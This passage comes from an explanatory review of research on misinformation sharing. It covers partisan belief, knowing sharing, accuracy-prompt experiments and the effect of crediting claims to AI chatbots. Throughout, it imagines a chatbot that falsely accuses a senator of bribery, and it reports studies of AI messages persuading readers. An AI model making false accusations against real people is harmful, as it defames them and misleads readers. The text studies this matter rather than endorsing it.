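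The researchers then tested whether these partisans' sharing intention also fell less than their change in belief would explain, and found no sign that it did (p = 0.859). People whose belief fell further also lowered their sharing intention further, but a fall of about 25 points in belief went with a fall of only about 3 points in sharing intention. The conclusions stayed the same when the researchers used yes-or-no answers about sharing, and people with stronger party attachments were no more resistant to change than others.

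Kang and colleagues conclude that partisanship spreads misleading information by protecting people's belief in it, and that it does not widen the gap between belief and sharing. Their data support the first claim better than the second. The correction barely changed anyone's intention to share, so there was almost no decline for partisanship to prevent. Given the group sizes and the spread of answers, the study could also have missed a difference of about two points, which is as large as the whole fall among people whose party the statement favoured.

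Under the sharing rule, a test that looks only at changes would also miss a large, constant S. Suppose a correction lowers p from 0.6 to 0.2 for two people who both have A = 4 and C = 4. One is loyal, with S = 5, and her sum falls from 3.4 to 1.8. The other has S = 3, and his falls from 1.4 to −0.2. Both sums fall by 1.6, so on a scale from 0 to 100 the two might seem to respond equally, but she goes on sharing and he stops, because only his sum falls below zero. The yes-or-no analysis is more likely to detect someone like her, so its null result is the stronger evidence against the identity account.

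Some American evidence also suggests that people believe the false claims they share. *The Game Theory of Fake News* (2021) found that users of misinformation sites preferred to engage with posts they thought were accurate. It also found no significant partisan difference in how closely people's intention to share a post followed how accurate they thought it was.

A null result on energy projections may not carry over to Dana's screenshot. The nuclear statements were half true, and even after the correction, people whose party the statement favoured rated it 57 out of 100 on average, so few of them can have doubted it as much as Dana doubts the bribe. The senator could also lose her seat over an accusation of bribery, while a projection for 2050 doesn't disgrace anyone, so S should be larger for a partisan who wants her gone. C may be larger too, because falsely accusing a named person is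 worse than misreading a forecast. There was some sign of such restraint in the experiments by Marie and colleagues, where partisans favoured their own side less when a fake story concerned Bernie Sanders or Mike Pence.

Kang and colleagues add that they did not tell respondents who would see the post, and that they ran the survey six months after a presidential election, when partisan feeling had probably cooled.

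### Lowering hostility towards opponents

Researchers can try to change how people feel about the other party instead of correcting a belief. Brendan Nyhan of Dartmouth College and eight current or former undergraduates tried this in May 2021 with 785 Americans who shared political news on Facebook or Twitter. *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment* (Calianos, Seo and colleagues) describes the experiment, and the journal version is Anderson, Byles and colleagues (2026).

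Participants played two rounds of a game in which another player could give them money. They believed this player supported the other party, but the researchers had invented the player. Half the participants received $8 in each round and the other half received nothing, and the researchers told everyone that their party was part of the reason. All of them then rated from 1 to 6 how likely they were to share various true and false political headlines.

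Facing a generous opponent rather than an ungenerous one narrowed the gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties' supporters by 4.7 points, or 0.15 standard deviations. If hostility drives false sharing, these participants should also have been less willing to share false headlines. Their estimated willingness was instead 0.12 points higher (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.28). For false headlines that favoured the participant's own party, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero.

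The same people clearly cared which side a headline helped. Those who had met the mean opponent were about one point more willing to share headlines that favoured their party, whether true or false. Some part of partisanship other than hostility may therefore be to blame, since people can also share to please allies or because they find flattering stories easier to believe. The experiment can't separate these reasons because it did not measure whether participants believed the headlines.

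The Dartmouth experiment also changed hostility very little. An earlier study with three rounds of the game had moved feelings towards the other party's supporters by 14.3 points. If the effect grows in proportion to the change in feeling, the Dartmouth results still allow for a drop of 0.3 points in false sharing for each standard deviation of hostility removed. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* quotes Berntzen, a researcher who worked on a similar experiment in nine democracies, who suggests that hostility in the United States may have become too high for an experiment to reduce. Osmundsen and colleagues found that people who dislike the other party share more links to false-news sites, and strong, lasting hostility could still be the cause, but the Dartmouth experiment makes their finding weaker evidence for that.

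### People who say they do it

Researchers have asked people directly in several surveys whether they share information they suspect is false. *Who knowingly shares false political information online?* (Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues, 2023) reports that 14 percent of 2,001 American adults surveyed in 2022 agreed or strongly agreed that they share political information on social media even though they "believe it may be false".

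That wording would cover Dana, but also anyone who occasionally posts an unconfirmed report. In *Individual differences in sharing false political information on social media*, Buchanan, Perach and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test, asking Americans whether they had ever shared a political news story "that you thought AT THE TIME was made up". In four samples, between 9 and 13 percent said yes. In the two samples asked about the past month, only about 2 percent had shared news they thought was made up, and another 3 to 5 percent had shared news they knew was exaggerated.

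Littrell and colleagues found no significant link between admitting to knowing sharing and either party or how partisan people were. If loyalty were the main reason for it, strong partisans should admit to it more often. People who admitted to it scored higher on paranoia and on antisocial traits such as sadism, and they were more likely to want to run for office and to support QAnon or the Proud Boys. They also tended to rate Trump, Biden and both major parties higher, and to report more volunteering, protesting and political violence. Some of them may have given high answers to everything, which would inflate the 14 percent, although the researchers removed participants who failed attention checks. Other people will have hidden what they do, which would make the figure too low.

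Many people who knowingly share a false story don't do it for their side. Buchanan and colleagues asked 67 people who had knowingly shared a false story to rate their reasons for sharing one story, from 1 (never for this reason) to 5 (very often).

| Reason | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Entertainment | 3.43 |
| Fighting false information | 3.02 |
| Prosocial activism, such as informing people | 2.86 |
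| Political self-expression | 2.78 |
| Awareness, such as balancing media bias | 2.59 |
| Attacking or manipulating others | 1.80 |

The 9 to 13 percent includes people who knowingly posted a fabricated story to mock it or warn others about it. The low rating for attacking others may be partly due to people's reluctance to call themselves manipulative. In the same sample, those who said they generally share political material to attack or manipulate others were more likely to have knowingly shared a false story, though the link fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

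Another of Buchanan and colleagues' studies comes closer to Dana's situation. They showed 627 Trump voters ten right-leaning headlines, five of them false, and asked which they would share. Participants then rated how likely each story was to be true. On average, they said they would or might share 1.89 of the five false headlines, and they rated 0.53 of those (28 percent) as probably untrue. More conservative participants were somewhat more willing to share false headlines overall (a correlation of 0.21), but hardly more willing to share the ones they thought untrue (0.06). This agrees with Kang and colleagues' view that partisanship affects sharing mostly through what people believe, although differences in loyalty would be hard to detect in a sample of only Trump voters.

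It is unclear whether these reports match behaviour. Littrell and colleagues note that people's accounts of their own lying tend to agree with behavioural tests of lying, but this is indirect support at best. Buchanan and colleagues checked directly by reading the 100 most recent retweets of 113 Twitter users. Seventeen users had passed on at least one false political story without debunking it. People who said they had shared falsehoods by accident had retweeted more of them (a correlation of 0.23), but those who said they had done it deliberately had not (−0.06). Only 15 people reported deliberate sharing, and a retweet doesn't show what the user thought, so this check could easily have missed a real connection.

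### Answers that support a side

Estimates that compare sharing with belief all assume that people report their beliefs honestly, but some people don't. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* describes a replication of a 2018 experiment by Schaffner and Luks, who showed people photographs of the crowds at Obama's and Trump's inaugurations and asked which showed more people. Obama's crowd was larger, yet more Republicans than Democrats picked Trump's. Because anyone could see the right answer, the researchers concluded that some Republicans were deliberately giving a wrong one to show support for Trump.

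If Dana answers surveys in that spirit, she will say the senator took the bribe, and the researcher will count her as a believer. Insincere answers make knowing sharing look rarer than it is. If the Trump voters in Buchanan and colleagues' study had privately doubted one in five of the false headlines that they were willing to share and did not call untrue, the proportion shared knowingly would rise from 28 to 42 percent. The Korean survey has the same problem. Participants who defended their party's statement after the correction may have privately accepted that it was misleading, in which case some of what looks like stubborn belief is a hidden belief–sharing gap.

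How common such answers are depends on the subject. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, tried several ways of discouraging them, including on the question of whether Obama is a Muslim, and concluded that they were not widespread. Graham and Yair (2023) concluded much the same about the claim that Democrats stole the 2020 election. Most people who were confident of the claim gave the same answer when asked again later. People who were merely cheering for their side might not bother to be consistent. The experiments that paid people for accurate answers also found no detectable change in how many false headlines favoring their own side they accepted. But *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle* (Garrett, Bond and Nisbet, 2025) still describes the sincerity of such answers as a matter of debate.

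People may be especially likely to answer insincerely about an accusation that appeared this morning, like the one against the senator. Few will have held a firm belief about it for long, and there is no penalty for saying "true".

### Sharing to cause disorder

Some people who post the screenshot may not care which party it hurts. In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) argue that some people who feel marginalised but want status spread hostile rumours hoping to bring down the whole political order and gain status in the confusion. They measured this wish with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". Across eight American studies, it strongly predicted willingness to share hostile rumours, even after they accounted for partisan motives.

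A 2018 preprint, *A Need for Chaos and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, says that such people share rumours to turn an audience against disliked elites, not because they believe the rumours. That would make them knowing sharers, or at least indifferent to the truth. Their posts about the senator would look exactly like Dana's. The difference would show only if a chatbot also accused the senator's opponent, because they would post that accusation and Dana would not.

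The evidence on how much these motives matter is mixed. The preprint reports that up to 40 percent of Americans have them to some degree, but most of Buchanan and colleagues' participants scored very low, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 7. The need for chaos was one of the two strongest predictors of admitting to knowing sharing in Littrell and colleagues' survey, but the two were not significantly related in Buchanan and colleagues' first study. PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* reports a study in which partisanship did not reliably predict who would share such theories, even when the theories suited the person's politics. All of this evidence is correlational, and none of it shows how many false posts come from people with these motives.

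### What the estimates count

| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Littrell and colleagues | 14% of adults | People who say they share political information they believe may be false |
| Buchanan and colleagues | 9–13% of participants | People who have ever shared a political story they thought was made up |
| Buchanan and colleagues | About 2% of participants | People who did so in the past month |
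| Pennycook and colleagues | 15.8% of false shares | False headlines that people chose to share just after rating them inaccurate |
| Buchanan and colleagues | 28% of false shares | False, right-leaning headlines that Trump voters would or might share and then rated probably untrue |

Percentages of people and percentages of shares can't be compared directly. Someone who once posted an invented story as a joke counts as much towards the 9 to 13 percent as someone who does it every day, and a few very active people could be responsible for a large part of the false stories that are shared knowingly.

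Going by the recorded answers, about 16 to 28 percent of false shares were knowing. Pennycook and colleagues asked about accuracy first, whereas Buchanan and colleagues asked about sharing first and also counted "maybe", which may explain part of the difference. The figure from Buchanan and colleagues is closer to Dana's case because every headline suited the participants' side. Embarrassment and insincere answers could mean the true proportion is above 28 percent, but it would have to be nearly twice that for most false shares to be knowing.

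## Whether accuracy prompts work on partisans and on real platforms

A reminder about accuracy should make people less likely to share a false statement if their doubt is latent, but it should do little if their doubt is active. The first prompt experiments favoured the inattention account, but they were run by the researchers who had proposed it. Critics asked whether the prompts work on Republicans, whether the effect lasts and whether it occurs outside surveys. The later experiments used headlines, news links and ordinary posts, so applying their results to chatbot statements is an inference.

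### What the prompts ask people to do

The original accuracy prompt asked people to judge one unrelated headline. *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* (2021) compares it with several alternatives among 9,070 Americans. Participants saw a prompt or no prompt, then said yes or no to sharing each of 20 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true.

| Prompt | What participants did | Sharing discernment |
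|---|---|---|
| One headline | Judged whether a headline on another subject was accurate | Up about 50% |
| Importance | Said how important it was to them to share only accurate news | Up about 50% |
| Tips | Read four digital-literacy tips from Facebook | Up about 50% |
| Eight headlines | Judged eight headlines and learned after each whether they were right | Up about 100% |
| Norms | Read that at least 80% of earlier respondents thought accuracy important | No detectable change |

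The 50 percent increase amounted to only about 3 percentage points, and the 100 percent increase to about 6. The improvement came mostly from people sharing fewer false headlines. Tips on spotting false news worked no better than a single question that explained nothing, which suggests that people already had the knowledge they needed but weren't using it.

Neither side of the debate can easily explain the result for the norms message. If people share falsehoods to please others, they should care that others value accuracy, and one version of the message said that Democrats and Republicans agreed on this. If they merely forget about accuracy, any sentence that mentions it should help. Participants may have skimmed the message, but they could have skimmed the tips too. Adding the message to the importance question did seem to make that question more effective.

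The most demanding prompt has people rate the accuracy of every headline just before deciding whether to share it. Few social media users would put up with this for long, but it halved the sharing of false headlines in the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues. Embarrassment may explain part of that drop.

### The size of the effect

*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* pools all 20 American prompt experiments that Pennycook and Rand's group ran between 2017 and 2020, including those that found no effect, with 26,863 participants in total. Overall, prompts increased discernment by 72 percent. Without a prompt, willingness to share false headlines averaged 0.341 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompts lowered it by 0.034, or 10 percent, and had no detectable effect on willingness to share true headlines.

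In the invented table of chatbot statements near the start, 35 percent of people would share a false congruent statement and 20 percent believed it. Reducing sharing by 10 percent would lower it to 31.5 percent. If belief stayed the same, the gap between sharing and belief would shrink from 15 points to 11.5, so more than three-quarters of it would remain.

Stronger prompts reduced the sharing of false headlines more. Judging a single headline reduced it by about 8 percent, while judging ten headlines, or judging one and also receiving another kind of prompt, reduced it by about 16 percent. These figures come from partly different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a single question doesn't fully overcome people's inattention to accuracy.

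In 15 of the pooled experiments, Pennycook and Rand knew how accurate other participants had found each headline. The less plausible a headline seemed, the more the prompt reduced sharing of it, with an average correlation of 0.77. In the experiments with attention checks, prompts had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of them. Both results fit the idea that a prompt works by bringing an existing doubt to mind, which can't happen if the reader has no doubt or doesn't notice the prompt.

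### A weaker replication

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated one of Pennycook's experiments on COVID-19 headlines for a Center for Open Science replication project, and reported the results in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* They found no effect with 701 participants. The project's rules then required a second round, and they found a small effect with 1,583 participants in total. Discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it, compared with 2.8 times in the original.

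The researchers looked at the data twice, which raises the chance of a false positive, and they had not planned a correction for this. The simplest correction would halve the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. The main analysis would pass (p = 0.017), but a second version of it would narrowly fail (p = 0.026). On its own, the replication is weak evidence that the prompts work, though its result is in the same direction as that of the much larger pooled analysis.

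Roozenbeek and colleagues also found borderline evidence that the effect was concentrated in the first few headlines people saw. Pennycook and Rand, in eight experiments with 10,236 participants, found that the prompt raised discernment by 0.065 for the first four headlines and by 0.045 for the rest, with no significant decline overall. The effect seems to weaken a little at first and then last for at least 20 or 30 headlines, which is one short sitting. Surveys like these don't measure whether Dana would remember a prompt from breakfast when she sees the screenshot at lunch.

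### Republicans, Democrats and strong partisans

In the replication, the prompt had a detectable effect on Democrats but not on Republicans, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). But in 2022 a group led by van der Linden wrote to *Psychological Science* that accuracy prompts had "little to no effect" on Republicans. Pennycook's group disagreed, and the two sides agreed to analyse the same data together.

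*On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024), led by Cameron Martel of MIT, covers 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. Van der Linden's side, which included Van Bavel, expected prompts to work less well on Republicans and treated the single-headline prompts as a critical test. Pennycook's side expected prompts to work on both parties. The teams ran 70 versions of the analysis because the answer might depend on how they defined a Republican or a conservative, which participants they excluded and which prompts they included.

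Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 versions of the analysis, and half of the versions also showed a significant difference between the parties. The single-headline prompts worked better on Democrats, as van der Linden's side had predicted, but the difference was not consistent across other prompts, exclusions and definitions of partisanship. *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides* (Fleischman, 2024) reports that prompts reduced false sharing by 3.3 to 14.6 percent among Republicans and by 7.6 to 19.1 percent among Democrats. If 35 percent of each party would otherwise share a false statement, that is a drop of about 1 to 5 percentage points for Republicans and 3 to 7 for Democrats.

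Pennycook told Fleischman that the teams never agreed on whether accuracy prompts really have a smaller effect on Republicans. They did settle the original dispute. The effect appeared in every analysis, so "little to no effect" is an inaccurate description.

Even a clear difference between the parties would be weak evidence about loyalty. Republicans might respond less because they believe more of the false headlines in these experiments, and so have fewer doubts for a prompt to remind them of. Devoted Democrats are also as partisan as devoted Republicans, so a test of the identity account should compare strong partisans with weak ones. The Dartmouth experiment on hostility, which also gave some participants an accuracy prompt, made this comparison. The prompt improved discernment, and there was no sign that its effect depended on how strongly people identified with their party or how much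 they disliked the other one. It worked best on people with little need for chaos, who presumably have less reason to spread a rumour they doubt.

With 785 people, though, that experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between strong and weak partisans. Its participants were also less extreme than the American conservatives and Spanish far-right voters studied by Pretus and colleagues, who found that prompts had no effect on them. Prompts may therefore work on most party supporters but not on the most devoted.

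### When the news flatters the reader

In the pooled experiments, prompts improved discernment more for headlines that suited the participant's party. Researchers tested the same question with a more intensive prompt in July 2021, using 279 Democrats and 290 Republicans. Half of the participants judged each headline's accuracy just before saying whether they would share it, and the others only said whether they would share it. The researchers predicted that judging accuracy would help people separate true from false but wouldn't change their preference for their own side.

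The first prediction was correct, although the improvement was small, but the second was wrong. Judging accuracy made people more reluctant to share headlines in general, and much more reluctant to share those that suited their side. Their partisan preference therefore shrank, but it remained large. People also became more reluctant to share some true headlines.

The sharing rule suggests why accuracy prompts have a larger effect on flattering news. A reminder lowers the hurried Dana's sum for the accusation against the other party's senator from 3 to −0.2, so she doesn't post it. For a screenshot accusing her own party's senator, S might be −3. She would scroll past it even without a reminder, so a reminder can't reduce her sharing further. A prompt can therefore have its largest effect on the statements partisans like to spread, unless their loyalty is so strong that S outweighs everything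 else.

Another result from the same experiment fits the identity account better. Even people who had first judged a headline's accuracy distinguished true from false less well when deciding what to share than when judging accuracy. Inattention can hardly explain this gap, because they had answered the accuracy question moments before. Some may have shared headlines they had just called false. Others may have declined to share true headlines that bored them, which would also widen the gap but spread no falsehoods.

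### Advertisements on Facebook and Twitter

Survey participants who are asked about accuracy may guess that the researchers want them to be careful, but social media users who scroll past an advertisement aren't trying to please a researcher. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports trials of advertisements with accuracy prompts on 33,043,471 Facebook users and 75,763 Twitter users.

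A team at Meta, which owns Facebook, ran the first trial in the United States in early 2023. Over three weeks, it replaced an average of 3.2 ordinary advertisements per user with accuracy prompts. These included tips for thinking critically before sharing and a nine-second video encouraging people to check for accuracy. The control group saw ordinary advertisements in the same places. The team counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's software had flagged it.

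Most users had shared no misinformation in the week before the trial, and the prompts had no detectable effect on them. Among those who had, the prompt reduced the number who shared any misinformation in the next hour by 2.6 percent, or about 26 of every 1,000 who would otherwise have done so. The prompts did not detectably reduce other posts. Over the full three weeks, Lin and colleagues found no significant effect on misinformation, which suggests that the effect of a weekly reminder wears off long before the next one arrives.

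University researchers ran the Twitter trial as four experiments in 2021 and 2022. Three targeted active users who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, posts about the "deep state", or hashtags linked to a Canadian protest against vaccine rules. For at least eight days, the users who received the advertisements saw about three a day, drawn from 50 videos.

| Trial | Outcome | Reduction |
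|---|---|---|
| Facebook, recent sharers | Users who shared any misinformation within an hour | 2.6% |
| Facebook, recent sharers | Users who shared any misinformation over three weeks | None detected |
| Twitter, recent sharers assigned to the advertisements | Low-quality reposts or protest hashtags | 3.7% |
| Twitter, estimate for recent sharers who saw at least one | Low-quality reposts or protest hashtags | 6.3% |

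The Twitter outcomes measure falsehood only roughly, because the researchers rated whole sites and a protest hashtag isn't a factual claim. The result also depends on which users the researchers count. The fourth experiment, with 81,290 less active users who had not recently shared low-quality news, found no effect, and an analysis that pooled all four experiments found none either. Lin and colleagues argue that people who weren't going to share misinformation can't share less of it. That is reasonable, but it means the 3.7 percent reduction applies to a select group and not to Twitter as a whole.

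On Twitter, the prompts seemed to work about equally well on Democrats and Republicans. But the margin of error on that comparison was larger than the effect of the prompts, so the result does little to settle the dispute between the two camps.

Survey experiments usually find a larger reduction in false sharing than advertisements produce. Lin and colleagues cite a 9.4 percent reduction in one experiment with over 34,000 people in 16 countries. They expect advertisements to do less because many users scroll past them and because flags on posts and websites are imprecise. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, Lin says that prompts designed to reach more people for longer could have a much larger effect. For example, a question built into the share button would reach people as they post.

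People may learn to ignore frequent prompts. Van der Linden and colleagues warn that such nudges seem to lose strength with repetition. The Twitter prompts did not weaken detectably during the campaign, perhaps because the videos varied, but the longest experiment lasted only 22 days.

### A field study of a different remedy

In a larger pair of studies on Twitter, a video that taught viewers to recognise emotional manipulation did not lead users to post less negative or more reliable material. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, registered their hypotheses in advance and targeted 967,640 users with either this video or a control video about children's learning. In the first study, about 0.47 percent of the links posted by each group led to unreliable sites.

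This is weak evidence against accuracy prompts, since the video taught a skill rather than just reminding people about accuracy. Twitter also showed the video to only about 7.5 percent of the targeted users, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones. If it had reduced unreliable sharing by 6 percent among those who saw it, the average across everyone targeted would have fallen by less than half a percent. Roozenbeek and colleagues think the low exposure probably explains their result.

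Their warning about time windows is more relevant to prompts. When they compared behaviour shortly before and after the campaign began, the estimated effect changed with the number of hours they included, and some windows gave significant effects in opposite directions. The Facebook result appears over one hour but not over three weeks. An hour is a sensible choice for a reminder that people soon forget, but repeating the trial with the window fixed in advance would make the result more convincing.

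### Prompts that also inform or persuade

Some newer prompts do more than remind people to consider accuracy. In *Good news or bad news?* (2025), researchers told high school students that positive content is more likely to be false. This made the students much less willing to share false items and slightly less willing to share true ones. A political version could warn people to be especially careful with claims that flatter their side. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* describes a prompt that told people spreading misinformation is wrong and harmful, then asked them about a headline's accuracy. The prompt worked even when false items were rare, as they are in most people's feeds.

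Such prompts may be more useful than a bare reminder, but they are worse tests of whether people already had doubts they weren't thinking about. The warning to students could have created a new doubt, which lowers p in the sharing rule. Telling people that sharing falsehoods is wrong could raise C, the guilt or embarrassment they expect. Either change could stop someone from sharing even if they had been thinking about accuracy all along.

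### What a successful prompt proves

When a neutral prompt reduces false sharing, some of the people it stopped must have had doubts they weren't considering. That doesn't show that most false sharing happens because people overlook their doubts. Suppose 35 out of 100 people would post the false screenshot about the senator, and a prompt reduces that number by 10 percent. Two very different groups of people could produce this result.

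| | Mostly latent doubt | Mostly active doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the accusation | 15 | 15 |
| Latent doubt | 14 | 4 |
| Active doubt | 6 | 16 |
| Stopped by the prompt | 3.5 (a quarter of those with latent doubt) | 3.5 (seven-eighths of those with latent doubt) |

Stronger prompts help distinguish the two groups. A 16 percent reduction, like the one from combined prompts, would stop between five and six of the 35 people from sharing, more than the four with latent doubt in the second group. If headlines are a fair guide to chatbot statements, latent doubt is probably more common than in that group. But even the strongest prompts leave many people willing to share, and the experiments don't show how many of them are knowingly sharing something false.

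Many people who share a flattering claim may believe it. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, Chinese readers judged whether debunked claims were true before saying whether they would share them, and they were more willing to share the ones they had wrongly accepted. An accuracy prompt wouldn't stop Dana's uncle either, because he would say the accusation is accurate and post it.

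## What changes when the speaker is a chatbot

Nearly all the experiments on sharing used news headlines. Their results apply to Dana's screenshot only if people treat a chatbot's claim about a senator much as they would treat the same claim in a headline. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same accusation but crediting it to a chatbot for some people and to a reporter or a friend for others. For each version, they would ask some people whether the accusation is true and others whether they would share it. Only the named source would differ, so any difference in answers between the versions would be a source effect.

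A short search found no experiment in which a chatbot makes claims about public figures that suit the reader's politics. Some studies name a chatbot as the speaker but use policy arguments, often ones the reader disagrees with. In others, the chatbot rates headlines instead of making the claim itself. All of these studies are indirect evidence about Dana.

### The machine's writing and the machine's name

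A chatbot's claims might spread differently from a person's because of how chatbots write, regardless of who readers think wrote them. Stefkovics and Gere (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, with about 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Each person saw eight short news items about the war in Ukraine. Half were written by AI and half were fake, but participants weren't told which were which. They were willing to share 31 percent of the AI-written items and 29 percent of the human-written ones, and rated 47 percent of the AI-written items and 44 percent of the human-written ones as mostly or completely real. So if naming a chatbot as the source changes sharing by much more than two points, its writing style is unlikely to be the reason.

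The gap between belief and sharing also varies with the setting. People in that survey rated 34 percent of the fake items as real and would share 26 percent, so sharing was 8 points lower than belief. Pennycook and colleagues found that sharing was about 19 points higher than belief for false headlines that suited American participants' own party. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the European survey's items were not chosen to flatter any party and the same people answered both questions.

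Telling people that an AI wrote a message made no detectable difference to their response in an American experiment. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 people a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labelled it as the work of "an expert AI model" or a human policy expert, or gave it no label. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The label had no significant effect on that rise, on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it. Nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label.

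This experiment measured both accuracy and sharing and kept the wording constant, but the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm opinions. Nobody's reputation was at stake, and neither party stood to gain much. Screenshots also don't usually come with an assurance that the chatbot is an expert. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* likewise found no significant difference in how much people relied on a misleading article whether its supposed author was an AI or a human, though the data favoured "no difference" by only about 2.5 to 1.

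### A speaker without an agenda

The named source seems to matter more when people read something they don't want to hear. In Lu, Tormala and Duhachek's *Receptive to AI* (2025), participants read an argument against their own view of universal healthcare. Those who thought ChatGPT had written it rated the source as less biased than those who thought an expert had (4.21 against 5.06). They also rated it as better informed (6.35 against 5.82) and less intent on persuading them (5.26 against 6.54).

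Lu and colleagues measured willingness to share in two further experiments. One attributed an argument about vaccination to either Google's chatbot Bard or a social media influencer, and the other attributed an argument about gun control to either the AI model PaLM 2 or an advocacy group. In both, people were more open to the argument and more willing to share it when they thought it came from AI. However, people can easily suspect influencers and advocacy groups of having an agenda, so the results may reflect distrust of those sources more than trust in AI. The comparison with an expert did not measure sharing. Tormala told Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages*, that the research does not depend on whether the information is accurate, so the same openness could help falsehoods spread.

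AI did much worse in an experiment about choosing news. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented social media posts. The posts came from Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a made-up outlet called "AI News", which supposedly published stories without human involvement. Some posts also carried a label attributing the article to a journalist or AI. For each pair, participants chose the post they trusted more and the one they would rather read. They rated news attributed to AI as poorly as news from the other side's outlets, and strongly preferred outlets on their own side. The researchers did not ask about sharing.

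These findings are compatible because the studies compared AI with different alternatives. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, people faced an unwelcome argument and had less reason to suspect the speaker's motives when the speaker was AI. People choosing news could pick an outlet they already liked. They may also have doubted that a machine could do a reporter's work, such as phoning people and checking documents. Being a machine is a handicap in some arguments too. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports that chatbots weakened those beliefs despite people's awareness that they were talking to AI.

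Dana would therefore probably trust the bribery story more if it came from a news outlet she likes. The senator's supporters, who don't want to hear the accusation, are the readers most like the participants in *Receptive to AI*. They might dismiss the story as partisan spite if it came from Dana, but hesitate if it seemed to come from a machine with no stake in the election.

That advantage depends on the chatbot seeming neutral, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged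 to the opposing party. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation.

ChatGPT reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points among those who saw the stronger warning. The stronger warning therefore removed 28 percent of ChatGPT's persuasive effect (95 percent confidence interval: 16 to 40 percent). It also cut the proportion of people who completely reversed their view from 34 to 22 percent. People who saw it wrote more and argued back more.

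Perceptions of bias already differ by party. Without a warning, Republicans in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their side. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks once they knew Grok had written them. The ChatGPT experiment concerned economic policy and persuasion, so it is unknown whether a reputation for bias also affects whether people share accusations.

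### "Even the chatbot admits it"

Dana might caption her screenshot "Even the chatbot admits it." The word "even" implies that the chatbot had no reason to accuse the senator, or had a reason to protect her. People generally find an accusation more convincing from a friend of the accused than from an enemy, so a chatbot's accusation could be more convincing if people think it shares the senator's politics.

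Suppose a viewer initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the senator took a bribe. The invented figures below show how much a single answer, posted without retries, should change that estimate.

| How the viewer sees the chatbot | Chance it accuses her if guilty | Chance it accuses her if innocent | Viewer's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against her party | 80% | 20% | 17% |
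| Neutral | 60% | 5% | 39% |
| Biased towards her party | 40% | 1% | 68% |

A Republican who thinks ChatGPT leans left should find it more convincing when it accuses a Democrat, because the accusation could seem like an admission against its own side. A reputation for bias that makes people resist a chatbot's unwelcome claims could therefore also make them believe its welcome ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only resistance to unwelcome claims, because their ChatGPT always argued against what the participant believed.

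The caption also implies that Leo didn't steer the chatbot toward its answer. If he worded his question to invite the accusation, or asked 20 times, the chatbot's left-wing reputation no longer makes the accusation more credible, because the chatbot may just have given him the answer he wanted.

Even if the chatbot doesn't convince Dana, she may think the senator's supporters will find its accusation harder to dismiss, and so expect posting it to help her side more. If that raised S from 3 to 3.5, her sum would be 3.5 + 0.8 − 4 = 0.3, and she would post the accusation while still putting the odds that it's true at one in five. Lu and colleagues measured how readers respond to AI, but no one has tested whether people who share screenshots anticipate that response.

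### Chatbot verdicts on other people's claims

People also use chatbots to check other people's claims, for example by tagging Grok under a post and asking whether it is true. The chatbot's verdict can change whether people believe a claim without changing whether they share it, or the reverse.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues' *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), an early experiment, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, in some cases with a fact-check from ChatGPT 3.5. It asked some people whether they believed the headlines and others whether they would share them. The model labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but it labelled only three of the 20 true ones true and gave uncertain verdicts on 13.

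Overall, ChatGPT's verdicts did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, either in what they believed or in what they would share. Fact-checks written by humans widened the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones by 9 points. The effects of ChatGPT's fact-checks depended on the verdict. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT called them false, and willingness to share them rose by 11.1 points when it called them true.

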